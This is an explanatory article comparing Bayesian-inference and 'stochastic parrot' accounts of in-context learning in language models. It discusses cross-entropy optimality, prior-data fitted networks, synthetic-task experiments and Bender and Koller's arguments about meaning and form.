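# Whether language models infer like Bayesians or match patterns: in-context learning and generalisation

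## In-context learning, priors and posteriors

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. After training, the network's numerical settings, called weights, stay fixed. The model can still often improve at a task by using examples or instructions in the prompt, which is the text a user gives it. This is called in-context learning.

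Researchers disagree about what in-context learning is. On the posterior account, it is exact or approximate statistical inference, in which the model estimates how likely each possible task is and predicts accordingly. On the parrot account, named after the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", models combine linguistic forms according to their statistics, without reference to meaning. Critics often draw a testable claim from the parrot account, known as the pattern-matching hypothesis, that models succeed only where a prompt superficially resembles their training data.

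### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training starts from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model goes through a large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and suit its users' preferences. These stages also change the weights, so they are not in-context learning.

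Pretraining reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base two, the loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and zero for certainty in the right token. Suppose a phrase continues with "the" in 70% of cases and with "a" in the rest. A model that gives "the" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.10 bits at 90% and 1.00 at 50%. In general, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each possible next token its true frequency given all the preceding text. The posterior account relies on a theorem that this forecast is Bayesian when hidden tasks generate the text.

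Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next token, with no explicit objective of learning from examples. Proponents of the posterior account, writing for the Stanford AI Lab, find in-context learning puzzling because users then ask the model to do something that looks quite different from its pretraining task.

### Learning from a prompt

Given the prompt "house: maison, bread: pain, cheese:", a capable model continues with "fromage", even though the prompt doesn't mention French or ask for a translation. Given only "cheese:", the same model with the same weights might continue with a price or a recipe.

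In-context learning became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights built at OpenAI and described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Brown, Mann and colleagues credit their co-author Alec Radford with first demonstrating in-context learning in language models. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no worked examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. Across the paper's benchmarks, larger models tended to benefit more from examples.

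Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task "from scratch" while processing the prompt or recognises a task it already learned in pretraining. They thought the answer varied from task to task. Unscrambling words or using a made-up word seemed likely to involve new learning, whereas the ability to translate had to come from pretraining. The cheese prompt supports their view of translation. Two word pairs cannot teach a model the French for cheese, so "fromage" has to come from the weights, and the pairs can only provide evidence that a French word should come next. The two accounts differ on how a model uses such evidence and how far the ability extends to unfamiliar tasks.

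### Bayes' rule and the posterior predictive

Bayesian statistics offers an exact standard for using evidence of this kind. It starts from a set of hypotheses. For in-context learning each hypothesis is a latent task, the unobserved rule or process that produced a sequence. The prior is the probability that each task has before any example appears. For a finite set of hypotheses, Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, writes Bayes' rule as

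P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′)

Here h is one hypothesis, e is the evidence, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result, P(h | e), is the posterior probability of h.

A forecast of the next item takes one more step. Each task makes its own forecast, and the posterior predictive is the average of those forecasts, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities:

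P(next | e) = Σ P(next | h) P(h | e)

Suppose a predictor allows for only two tasks, translating a word into French (prior 3/4) and copying it (prior 1/4). The prompt begins "table: table". The French for "table" is also "table", so both tasks produce this pair and their probabilities don't change. If the next word is "bread:", the posterior predictive gives 3/4 to "pain" and 1/4 to "bread". If the prompt had also included "house: maison", the probability of copying would have fallen to zero and the probability of "pain" would have risen to 1. The predictor doesn't have to choose one task, because it weights each task's prediction by that task's posterior probability.

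A coin shows the same calculation with a continuous range of hypotheses. Let θ be the coin's bias, the probability that it lands heads, and let the prior be uniform, so that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The coin then lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. A coin of bias θ produces any particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails with probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and because the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape. It peaks at 0.7. The forecast for the next toss, however, is the average of θ over the whole posterior:

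∫ θ⁸(1 − θ)³ dθ / ∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

The general formula is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. With no tosses it gives 1/2. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses it gives 0.6996, so the prior hardly matters by then.

The prior matters a good deal when there are few tosses. If the coin came from a bag in which half the coins are fair and half have a bias of 0.7, the same 7 heads in 10 give a probability of about 0.69 that it is the biased type, and the posterior predictive for heads is about 0.64. Both forecasts, 0.67 and 0.64, correctly apply Bayes' rule to the same tosses. The statement that a system "predicts like a Bayesian" is therefore incomplete without a specified prior. On the posterior account, pretraining supplies this prior. Tasks that are common in the training data start with a high probability, so the model needs few examples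 to identify them.

### Tasks, weights and two kinds of generalisation

In machine learning, "posterior" can refer to a distribution over a network's weights or over latent tasks, and the two are easily confused. A posterior over weights gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given the training data, and a researcher can use it to average the forecasts of all those networks. Ordinary training does not produce one, since it ends with a single setting. A posterior over latent tasks gives probabilities to the tasks the prompt might involve, and it changes with each new example while the weights stay fixed. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, claim to have found Bayesian prediction in small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They state that they mean a posterior predictive over latent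 tasks and make no claim about weights.

The task posterior still depends on the weights, because they store whatever procedure turns a prompt into a forecast. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "amortized" inference. Pretraining finds the inference rule once, and the model then reuses it on every prompt without applying Bayes' rule to an explicit prior. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compare in-context learning with another form of learning to learn, in which training on many tasks produces good starting weights and each new task adjusts them slightly. Those starting weights act like a prior, whereas the weights used for in-context learning act more like a probability distribution over tasks, which the prompt then narrows.

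"Generalisation" is ambiguous in a similar way. In ordinary supervised learning, it means handling new inputs for the same task, as when a spam filter trained on one set of e-mails sorts others. In-context learning involves generalising to a new task. Every prompt can have its own rule, as *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new input.

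Suppose a network is pretrained on tosses from thousands of coins, each with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. It might forecast well only for those coins. It might also forecast well for a new coin within that range, such as one with a probability of 0.47, or even for one outside it, such as 0.9. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only 0.4 to 0.6 will never put the chance of heads above 0.6, however long the run of heads, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. A network that went higher for the 0.9 coin would therefore forecast better than the posterior calculated from its training tasks. This would count against the pattern-matching hypothesis, and also against the strictest posterior account, in which the prior is simply the mix of tasks seen in pretraining. The example is imaginary, but *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*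 (2025) reports all three outcomes in small networks, depending on how varied the training tasks were.

### Outputs, mechanisms and meaning

The functional claim is that a model's outputs equal those of a Bayesian predictor, however the model computes them. It is true of any model whose forecasts match the posterior predictive. The stronger, mechanistic claim is that the model's internal computation represents probabilities over hypotheses and updates them.

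The coin example shows how the functional and mechanistic claims differ. A simple counter can add one to the number of heads, add two to the number of tosses, and divide the first result by the second. After 7 heads in 10 tosses it outputs 8/12, and for every sequence it gives the same forecast as a Bayesian with a uniform prior. The counter therefore satisfies the functional claim, but it stores only two numbers and has no list of biases with probabilities attached. A defender of the mechanistic claim could reply that the two counts determine the whole posterior, so the counter does encode it in a sense. This is a fair point, which means that anyone who asserts or denies the mechanistic claim needs to explain what "represents" requires.

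Griffiths and colleagues warn against inferring mechanism from output. Bayes' rule can describe the ideal solution to a problem or a procedure that a system carries out, and behaviour that fits the first description tempts people to assume the second. Griffiths and colleagues rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, illustrate the levels with bird flight. All flying birds must obey the same aerodynamic principles, but they differ in how they flap and soar. The functional claim is at the computational level, like the aerodynamic principles, and the mechanistic claim is at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues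 add that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the system's departures from the ideal show what still needs explaining.

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for in-context learning, and not all of them involve probabilities over hypotheses. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), covers Bayesian inference, the idea that a model's layers imitate gradient descent (the step-by-step error reduction used in training), and work on induction heads, components that continue a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Some of these procedures could produce forecasts close to the Bayesian ones, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity such as the coin's estimated bias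 from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. A better test is to alter that activity and see whether the forecast changes as it should. Van Duijn and colleagues rate such interventions as the strongest but scarcest evidence, in part because they require access to a model's weights, which restricts most of the work to small models and narrow tasks.

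Whether the model understands the text is a separate question. The counter forecasts coin tosses without any concept of a coin. Wu argues that correct posterior prediction cannot by itself establish understanding, because Bayes' rule describes how probabilities move among hypotheses that already have an interpretation and does not explain how a learner came to understand them. Researchers have not agreed on an answer. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

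Much of the dispute between the posterior account and the parrot account arises because people answer one of these questions with evidence about another. A close match between a model's forecasts and a calculated posterior supports the functional claim, but enthusiasts also cite it as proof of a Bayesian mechanism, or even of understanding. Sceptics do the reverse when they argue that a model cannot infer anything without access to the world its words describe. The coin counter also lacks that access, yet its forecast of 8/12 is correct.

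## The case that language models infer a posterior

The posterior account starts from the fact that sentences in the same document tend to share a topic and a format, so a reader who has worked out what kind of document it is can predict the rest more accurately. Proponents at the Stanford AI Lab call the hidden variable behind this coherence a "concept". A concept for news topics, for instance, would cover the vocabulary of news stories, the way journalists write them, and the relation between a story and its topic. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the concept from the preceding text, and a prompt with worked examples requires the same inference. On this view, the examples help the model "locate" a skill it acquired in pretraining rather than teach it a new one.

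Every part of a prompt can therefore be evidence, including the inputs, the set of possible answers and the format. Proponents at Stanford use this to explain why examples with randomly chosen labels can still help. The main support for the account, however, is a mathematical result about the loss that pretraining reduces.

### The cross-entropy theorem

Suppose that a process draws a task θ with probability P(θ) and then draws a sequence of tokens from that task. Let c be the tokens so far and x the next one. A predictor q gives x the probability q(x | c), and its expected cross-entropy loss is

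L(q) = −Σ P(c) Σ P(x | c) log q(x | c)

where the first sum runs over contexts c and the second over tokens x. The task doesn't appear in this expression, because the loss depends only on the text. For each context, the inner part splits into two terms:

−Σ P(x | c) log q(x | c) = H(P(· | c)) + KL(P(· | c) ‖ q(· | c))

H is the entropy of the true next-token distribution, which no predictor can change. The KL divergence measures how far the predictor's forecast is from that distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when q(x | c) equals P(x | c) for every context that can occur. By the ordinary rules of probability,

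P(x | c) = Σ P(θ | c) P(x | θ, c)

with the sum over tasks. This is the posterior predictive.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, applied this argument to networks that train on many tasks. They explain that nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because drawing a task and then a sequence from it already filters the training data by that rule. Among the sequences that begin with c, a fraction P(θ | c) came from task θ. A network that matches the frequencies of the continuations therefore matches the posterior predictive.

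A hypothetical corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 9,000 follow task A and 1,000 follow task B. One kind of example has a 20% probability under A and 80% under B, so it is four times as likely under B. The table shows how many documents begin with a run of these examples.

| Examples so far | Documents from A | Documents from B | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 800 | 0.31 |
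| 2 | 360 | 640 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 72 | 512 | 0.88 |

Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities. The odds on B start at 1 to 9, and each example multiplies them by four. If documents from A continue with "yes" and documents from B with "no", the lowest-loss forecast after two examples gives "no" a probability of 0.64.

The theorem identifies the best possible predictor. Four further premises are necessary to conclude that a particular model behaves like it:

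- The training data are extensive enough to reveal the true frequencies.
- The network has the capacity to represent the posterior predictive.
- The optimisation procedure finds weights that do so.
- The test prompts come from the same mixture of tasks as the training data.

Ortega and colleagues attach similar conditions to their result. They also warn that on inputs absent from training, such as longer sequences, a network's accuracy depends on how well it generalises.

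### How close trained networks come to the optimum

Researchers can check the premises about data, capacity and optimisation by choosing the mixture themselves, so that they know the correct posterior. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries a memory forward, on sequences of ten tosses from coins of unknown bias. In theory the network needs to track only the numbers of heads and tails, like the coin counter. Its plotted memory states formed a grid that closely resembled the counter's.

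In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) systematically compared trained networks with ideal Bayesian solutions on ten prediction tasks and four "bandit" tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. They trained ten recurrent networks per task, with 20 steps in each episode. The networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian solutions, which supports the functional claim for these tasks.

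The evidence for the mechanistic claim was more mixed. Mikulik and colleagues tested whether they could translate the network's internal states into Bayesian ones, and Bayesian states into the network's, and still get the right outputs. The first translation worked well, but the second was less reliable. They suspect that the networks keep details that a Bayesian discards. For example, a Bayesian coin predictor ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may end up in different states. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that mapped closely onto the Bayesian states, probably because a large random network stores nearly everything it receives. A match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

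Prior-data fitted networks turn the theorem into a practical method. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, start with a prior from which a computer can draw artificial datasets. They repeatedly draw a task and a dataset, hide some of the labels, and train a transformer to predict them from the remaining data. The weights then stay fixed. Given a real dataset and a new input, the network returns a probability distribution for the input's label in a single pass. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, where the user fits a model to each new dataset.

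Müller and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The network's averages and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. They then tried a more complicated prior, for which no exact formula exists. They could still compare methods by their loss, which equals the expected KL divergence from the true posterior predictive plus a constant, so a lower loss means a closer match. The network was closer to the true posterior predictive than two standard approximations were, and it ran more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

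The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which predicts missing values in tables. TabPFN's developers pretrained it on about 130 million synthetic datasets from structural causal models, which describe how some variables affect others, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). In 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* reported that TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. The University of Freiburg says TabPFN has been downloaded over 3 million times. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version that handles a million rows and ranks first on seven benchmarks. Researchers have built tools on TabPFN for forecasting, causal inference and survival analysis.

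The choice of prior strongly affects how well such models work. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) attributes the strong results of Amazon's competing model to a wider mix of synthetic training data, which in Bayesian terms is a broader prior. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that tabular foundation models, the group that includes TabPFN, were the strongest family overall, but that methods based on decision trees and carefully tuned neural networks often did better when computing time was limited. Prior Labs also reports that tuned conventional networks still do better on very large tables and on tests with rows from a later period or an unfamiliar group, such as a new hospital. Size may explain much of this advantage, because TabPFN-3.5 matches the best alternatives on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

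These networks show that a transformer can approximate Bayesian prediction very closely, at least for priors that researchers can check. The benchmark results are less direct evidence, because they measure accuracy on real tables rather than distance from a known posterior. The analogy with language models is also incomplete. The designers of a prior-data fitted network choose its prior and train it specifically to learn from datasets, whereas nobody specified the prior behind internet text.

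Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse how far a model falls short of the ideal. For numerical predictions and squared error, they divide a model's expected error into two parts:

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and an ideal Bayesian's. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even an ideal Bayesian would still have after seeing the examples in the prompt. Better pretraining can reduce the Bayes gap, but only more examples can reduce the posterior variance.

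Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper limit on the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here N is the number of pretraining prompts, p is their length, m is the number of features the network learns, d is the effective dimension of an example, and α describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the data. A larger network can approximate the Bayesian predictor more closely, but it needs more data. They also prove that when the number of task types is fixed and each example helps to tell them apart, the error from not knowing the type falls exponentially with the number of examples.

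Wakayama and Suzuki then trained a transformer with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. It could often identify the type of function from about three examples. A formula that combined N and p explained 91% of the variation in the measured Bayes gap, compared with 3% for N alone and 2% for p alone. They treat this as support for the general form of their result, but not for its exact exponents.

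The title of Wakayama and Suzuki's paper overstates their theorems. Their division of error into a Bayes gap and posterior variance holds for any predictor, even a very poor one with a large Bayes gap. Their limit on the gap does not cover standard transformers, whose attention weights vary with the prompt. They also suggest that language models have so much pretraining data that posterior variance is essentially the only error left. This is true only if users' prompts resemble the pretraining mixture, and few-shot prompts often don't.

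### Prompts that differ from the training text

*Universal priors* (2026) found that a pretrained transformer was very close to an exact Bayesian estimator on data from its training distribution. On inputs longer than those in training, its behaviour fitted an "α-posterior", which raises the likelihood to a power α before applying Bayes' rule. With α = 1/2, each example in the earlier problem would double the odds on B instead of quadrupling them.

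A prompt made of separate examples differs more from ordinary text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked when a model could still infer the right concept from such a prompt. They represented pretraining documents with hidden Markov models, which move through a series of hidden states and produce a token at each step. In their set-up, every token in a document depends on the same concept, which determines the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

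One of their illustrations uses short biographies, which typically go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A prompt might contain "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Each example moves from a name to a nationality, as a biography would, but the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is unusual in a biography. Such jumps make the whole prompt improbable under the pretraining distribution and can provide misleading evidence about the concept.

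Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still find the right concept, θ*, if the evidence within each example outweighs the possible error from the jumps. For every rival concept θ, the condition is

Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up, over the tokens j of one example, how much predictions under the rival concept differ from those under the correct one. The right side bounds the error from the example's unusual starting point and from the separator between examples. When the condition holds, each rival's weight shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, and the model's most likely answer becomes the correct one. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding more separators or unusual starting points.

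In the problem with tasks A and B, each example multiplied the odds on B by four, and B overtook A after two examples. If each jump also favoured A by a factor of three, the odds on B would grow by a factor of only 4/3 per example, and B would need eight examples to overtake A. If each jump favoured A by a factor of five, further examples would make the inference worse.

Some concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, but they also make similar predictions. Xie and colleagues show that the extra error here falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples. Their theorems assume that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that this distribution includes the prompt's concept. The main theorem also covers only the most likely answer as the number of examples approaches infinity, which is a weaker result than showing that the model's full forecast matches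 the posterior predictive.

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues created a synthetic dataset called GINC. It has five concepts and 1,000 pretraining documents containing about 10 million tokens. They tested transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on prompts with up to 64 examples of three to ten tokens each. Accuracy generally rose with both the number and the length of the examples. The table gives results for 64 examples of ten tokens, with vocabularies of 50 and 150 tokens.

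| Network | Loss on new text (50 tokens) | Prompt accuracy (50 tokens) | Prompt accuracy (150 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 99.2% |

When Xie and colleagues pretrained a transformer on only one concept, examples in the prompt didn't improve its accuracy. In-context learning also failed after pretraining on random sequences, even though these contained every possible transition between tokens. The network therefore needed documents with different underlying concepts, not just exposure to many local patterns, which supports the posterior account. But in-context learning also failed when the prompts used five concepts absent from pretraining. Both a Bayesian with no prior probability on those concepts and a system that only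 matched familiar patterns would fail in this case.

The GINC results also show that a lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee better in-context learning. With the smaller vocabulary, the LSTM had a slightly worse loss than the 16-layer transformer but was 11 percentage points more accurate on prompts. Rearranging the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. For exchangeable data, an exact Bayesian would give the same forecast in any order. Text from a hidden Markov model isn't exchangeable, so some variation is consistent with exact Bayesian inference, but accuracy scores alone cannot show how much.

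Proponents at the Stanford AI Lab acknowledge that real language models can succeed on tasks that seem absent from their training data. In an experiment they cite, GPT-3 learned almost perfectly an artificial rule that matched sports with animals and vegetables with sports. They reply that a concept may combine several hidden variables, such as one for grammar and another for meaning, so a model could infer a new combination of familiar parts. This is plausible, but researchers can test it only if they specify the parts in advance. Otherwise they could explain any success as a new combination and any failure as a gap in the prior.

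### What a low loss leaves open

The theorem compares average losses, so a model can come very close to the optimum overall and still do badly on rare prompts. If one context in a million is a few-shot prompt, and a model's loss on those contexts is 5 bits above the optimum, the error adds only 0.000005 bits to the average. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) treats the theory of optimal prediction as well understood, but raises the question of whether trained networks can approach the Bayesian solution. The small experiments show that they can when the tasks are simple and the training covers them thoroughly, but don't establish this for every kind of prompt that a language model receives.

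The theorem also holds for any architecture, so a transformer, a recurrent network and a table of continuation frequencies would all have the same optimum, given enough capacity. The theorem therefore cannot explain why one architecture learns better from prompts than another, as happened on GINC, or what procedure a network uses.

The probabilities of the training sequences don't identify a unique set of hidden tasks. Suppose a machine produces coin tosses without any hidden bias, by setting the probability of heads at each step to (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), counting only earlier tosses. Its sequences have exactly the same probabilities as those from a coin whose unknown bias has a uniform prior, so no amount of training on them could reveal whether a hidden bias existed. The ideal forecast is the same in both cases, and a Bayesian can describe it as an average over possible biases even if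 the data didn't arise that way.

Proponents can accept these points and still defend the functional claim. They see it as an advantage that the result doesn't depend on the details of the network, because this explains why different architectures arrive at similar predictions. The Stanford proponents say that their framework covers only the effect of pretraining data, and that model size, architecture and the training objective need further study.

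### Models changed after pretraining

The theorem is about a model that minimises cross-entropy on its pretraining data, but chatbots get further training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests and good responses. This usually still minimises cross-entropy, so the theorem could apply to the new data, but the ideal predictor would now reflect a different mixture of tasks. Brief tuning may also leave the model far from the optimum for either mixture.

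Reinforcement learning changes the training objective from predicting text to increasing a reward. Suppose that two examples have raised the probability of task B to 0.64, and that the model earns one point for an answer that fits the true task. The best strategy is to give B's answer every time, but the posterior predictive assigns that answer a probability of 0.64. After successful reinforcement learning, the model's output probabilities would therefore no longer be a Bayesian forecast of text.

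When developers train a model on a reward, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its probability under the earlier model multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, but with a function of the reward in place of the likelihood. The trained model therefore favours answers that score well, whether or not they are likely continuations.

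One reply is that a model may still need a posterior to choose its answers. In the example above, it has to rank B as more probable than A. Ortega and colleagues extend their analysis to reinforcement learning and argue that an agent trained to maximise reward across many tasks should learn to act on the evidence as an ideal Bayesian would. Mikulik and colleagues' bandit results support this for simple problems. The argument is harder to apply to chatbots, because their rewards may depend on human preferences and nobody has specified the full range of tasks the rewards should cover.

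Another reply treats later training as a change in the prior. Wakayama and Suzuki cite work by Arora and colleagues (2025), whose Bayesian model predicts that behaviours suppressed by later training can return when a prompt contains many examples of them. Suppose later training reduces the prior probability of B from 0.1 to 0.001. If each example still multiplies the odds of B by four, five examples make B slightly more likely than A. The Stanford AI Lab proponents also treat a written instruction as direct evidence about the task, which would explain why instructions can replace examples.

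The hypothesis in these replies is reasonable for tuned models, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Later training could also change how strongly a model responds to each example, or make it respond differently to different kinds of evidence. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to measure how the odds change as they add examples, both before and after tuning. If tuning changes only the prior, each example should multiply the odds by the same factor in both versions.

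## The case that language models repeat patterns without meaning

The evidence for the posterior account comes from comparing one set of predictions with another, while the parrot account is about how words relate to the things people use them to talk about. Its proponents can accept that a language model predicts text very accurately and still deny that it understands the text or means anything by it.

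### The passage that introduced the phrase

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of building ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper uses "language model" for any system trained to predict strings of text. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru led a Google team on AI ethics with Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and she left the company in the dispute that followed.

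*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that machine-written text seems coherent because of how people read it. Two people in conversation share background knowledge, intend to convey something, and keep track of what the other thinks. Readers apply the same skills to any fluent text, so they imagine an author even when they know nothing about who or what produced it. According to the paper, a language model's text has no such intention behind it and isn't based on a model of the world or of the reader's mind, so any meaning a reader finds in it is an illusion. It describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning".

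Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, to illustrate the reader's part in making a program seem to understand. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and psychologists talked of using it to widen access to therapy. The impression of being understood is therefore poor evidence that a program understands. The example doesn't establish that every fluent program lacks understanding, because a large neural network works very differently from a short list of rules.

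In a footnote to the 2021 passage, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors accept that developers can steer a model towards a style or topic, but deny that this gives it communicative intent. One way to distinguish steering from intent, they suggest, is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. This test depends partly on law and institutions, because a company could accept responsibility for its chatbot's statements without changing the model's weights.

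Most of the paper is about other risks, including the environmental and financial costs of large models. It also argues that a huge dataset is not necessarily representative. The training text for GPT-2, for example, came from pages linked on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men. Developers also collect more text than they can document, which makes it hard to trace a model's faults to their source. The paper discusses harms such as abusive output, leaks of personal information and easily produced extremist propaganda. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper recommends collecting only as much data as developers can afford to document.

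Bender and colleagues argue in one section that benchmarks for language understanding can mislead researchers, because models exploit accidental cues. If the right answers in a reading test happened to contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model could score well without following the text. They cite experiments that removed such cues as evidence that the models didn't really understand language, and conclude that language models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". They don't say which tasks those are, and much of the later dispute is about how wide a range they cover.

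### Bender and Koller's argument

The 2021 paper takes its theory of meaning from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) restates the theory's definition of form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on paper, pixels, bytes or movements of the mouth. The theory defines meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

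Bender and Koller write this relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is an intention that someone can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. If a guest says "It's cold in here", the expression is a string of words, and the intention may be to get the host to close a window. The window and the wish to have it closed are not themselves made of words. Their argument then runs as follows:

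1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data supply only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one of the things it relates.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning from its training data.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. It gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

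The octopus does well at small talk because it has seen many similar exchanges. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can't build the catapult or work out what would happen. A may still accept a vague compliment, believing it came from B. Finally, when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, the octopus has no useful reply.

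The story supports two conclusions. The conclusion about behaviour is that a system that has learned only from form will fail when a new situation calls for knowledge of the world. The conclusion about meaning is that the octopus didn't understand the small talk either, even though its replies were good enough to fool A. If a system trained only on form gave A excellent advice, that would refute the conclusion about behaviour. It wouldn't refute the conclusion about meaning, because Bender and Koller base that on how the octopus learned, not on how well it replied.

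Chatbots can now give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller's defenders can point out that the octopus saw only two people's messages, whereas a language model trains on trillions of tokens that include plenty of advice about bears, so the situation isn't new to it. That defence is fair, but it makes the behavioural conclusion much weaker, because a system trained on form would fail fewer ordinary questions the more of human life people have written about.

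### Does meaning require something outside language?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the premise that meaning requires a link to the world. They argue that reference, the connection between a word and an object, is only loosely tied to meaning. "Unicorn", for example, has a meaning although there are no unicorns. On their view, a concept gets much of its meaning from its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts. Van Duijn and colleagues cite "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which nobody learns by perceiving the thing itself. A model trained on text could learn the relations that give such words their meaning.

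Piantadosi and Hill also argue that if conceptual roles are relations among a system's internal states, a model's architecture, training data and objective aren't enough to determine whether it has meanings. Researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. This undercuts the octopus argument's strategy of drawing a conclusion from the training data alone.

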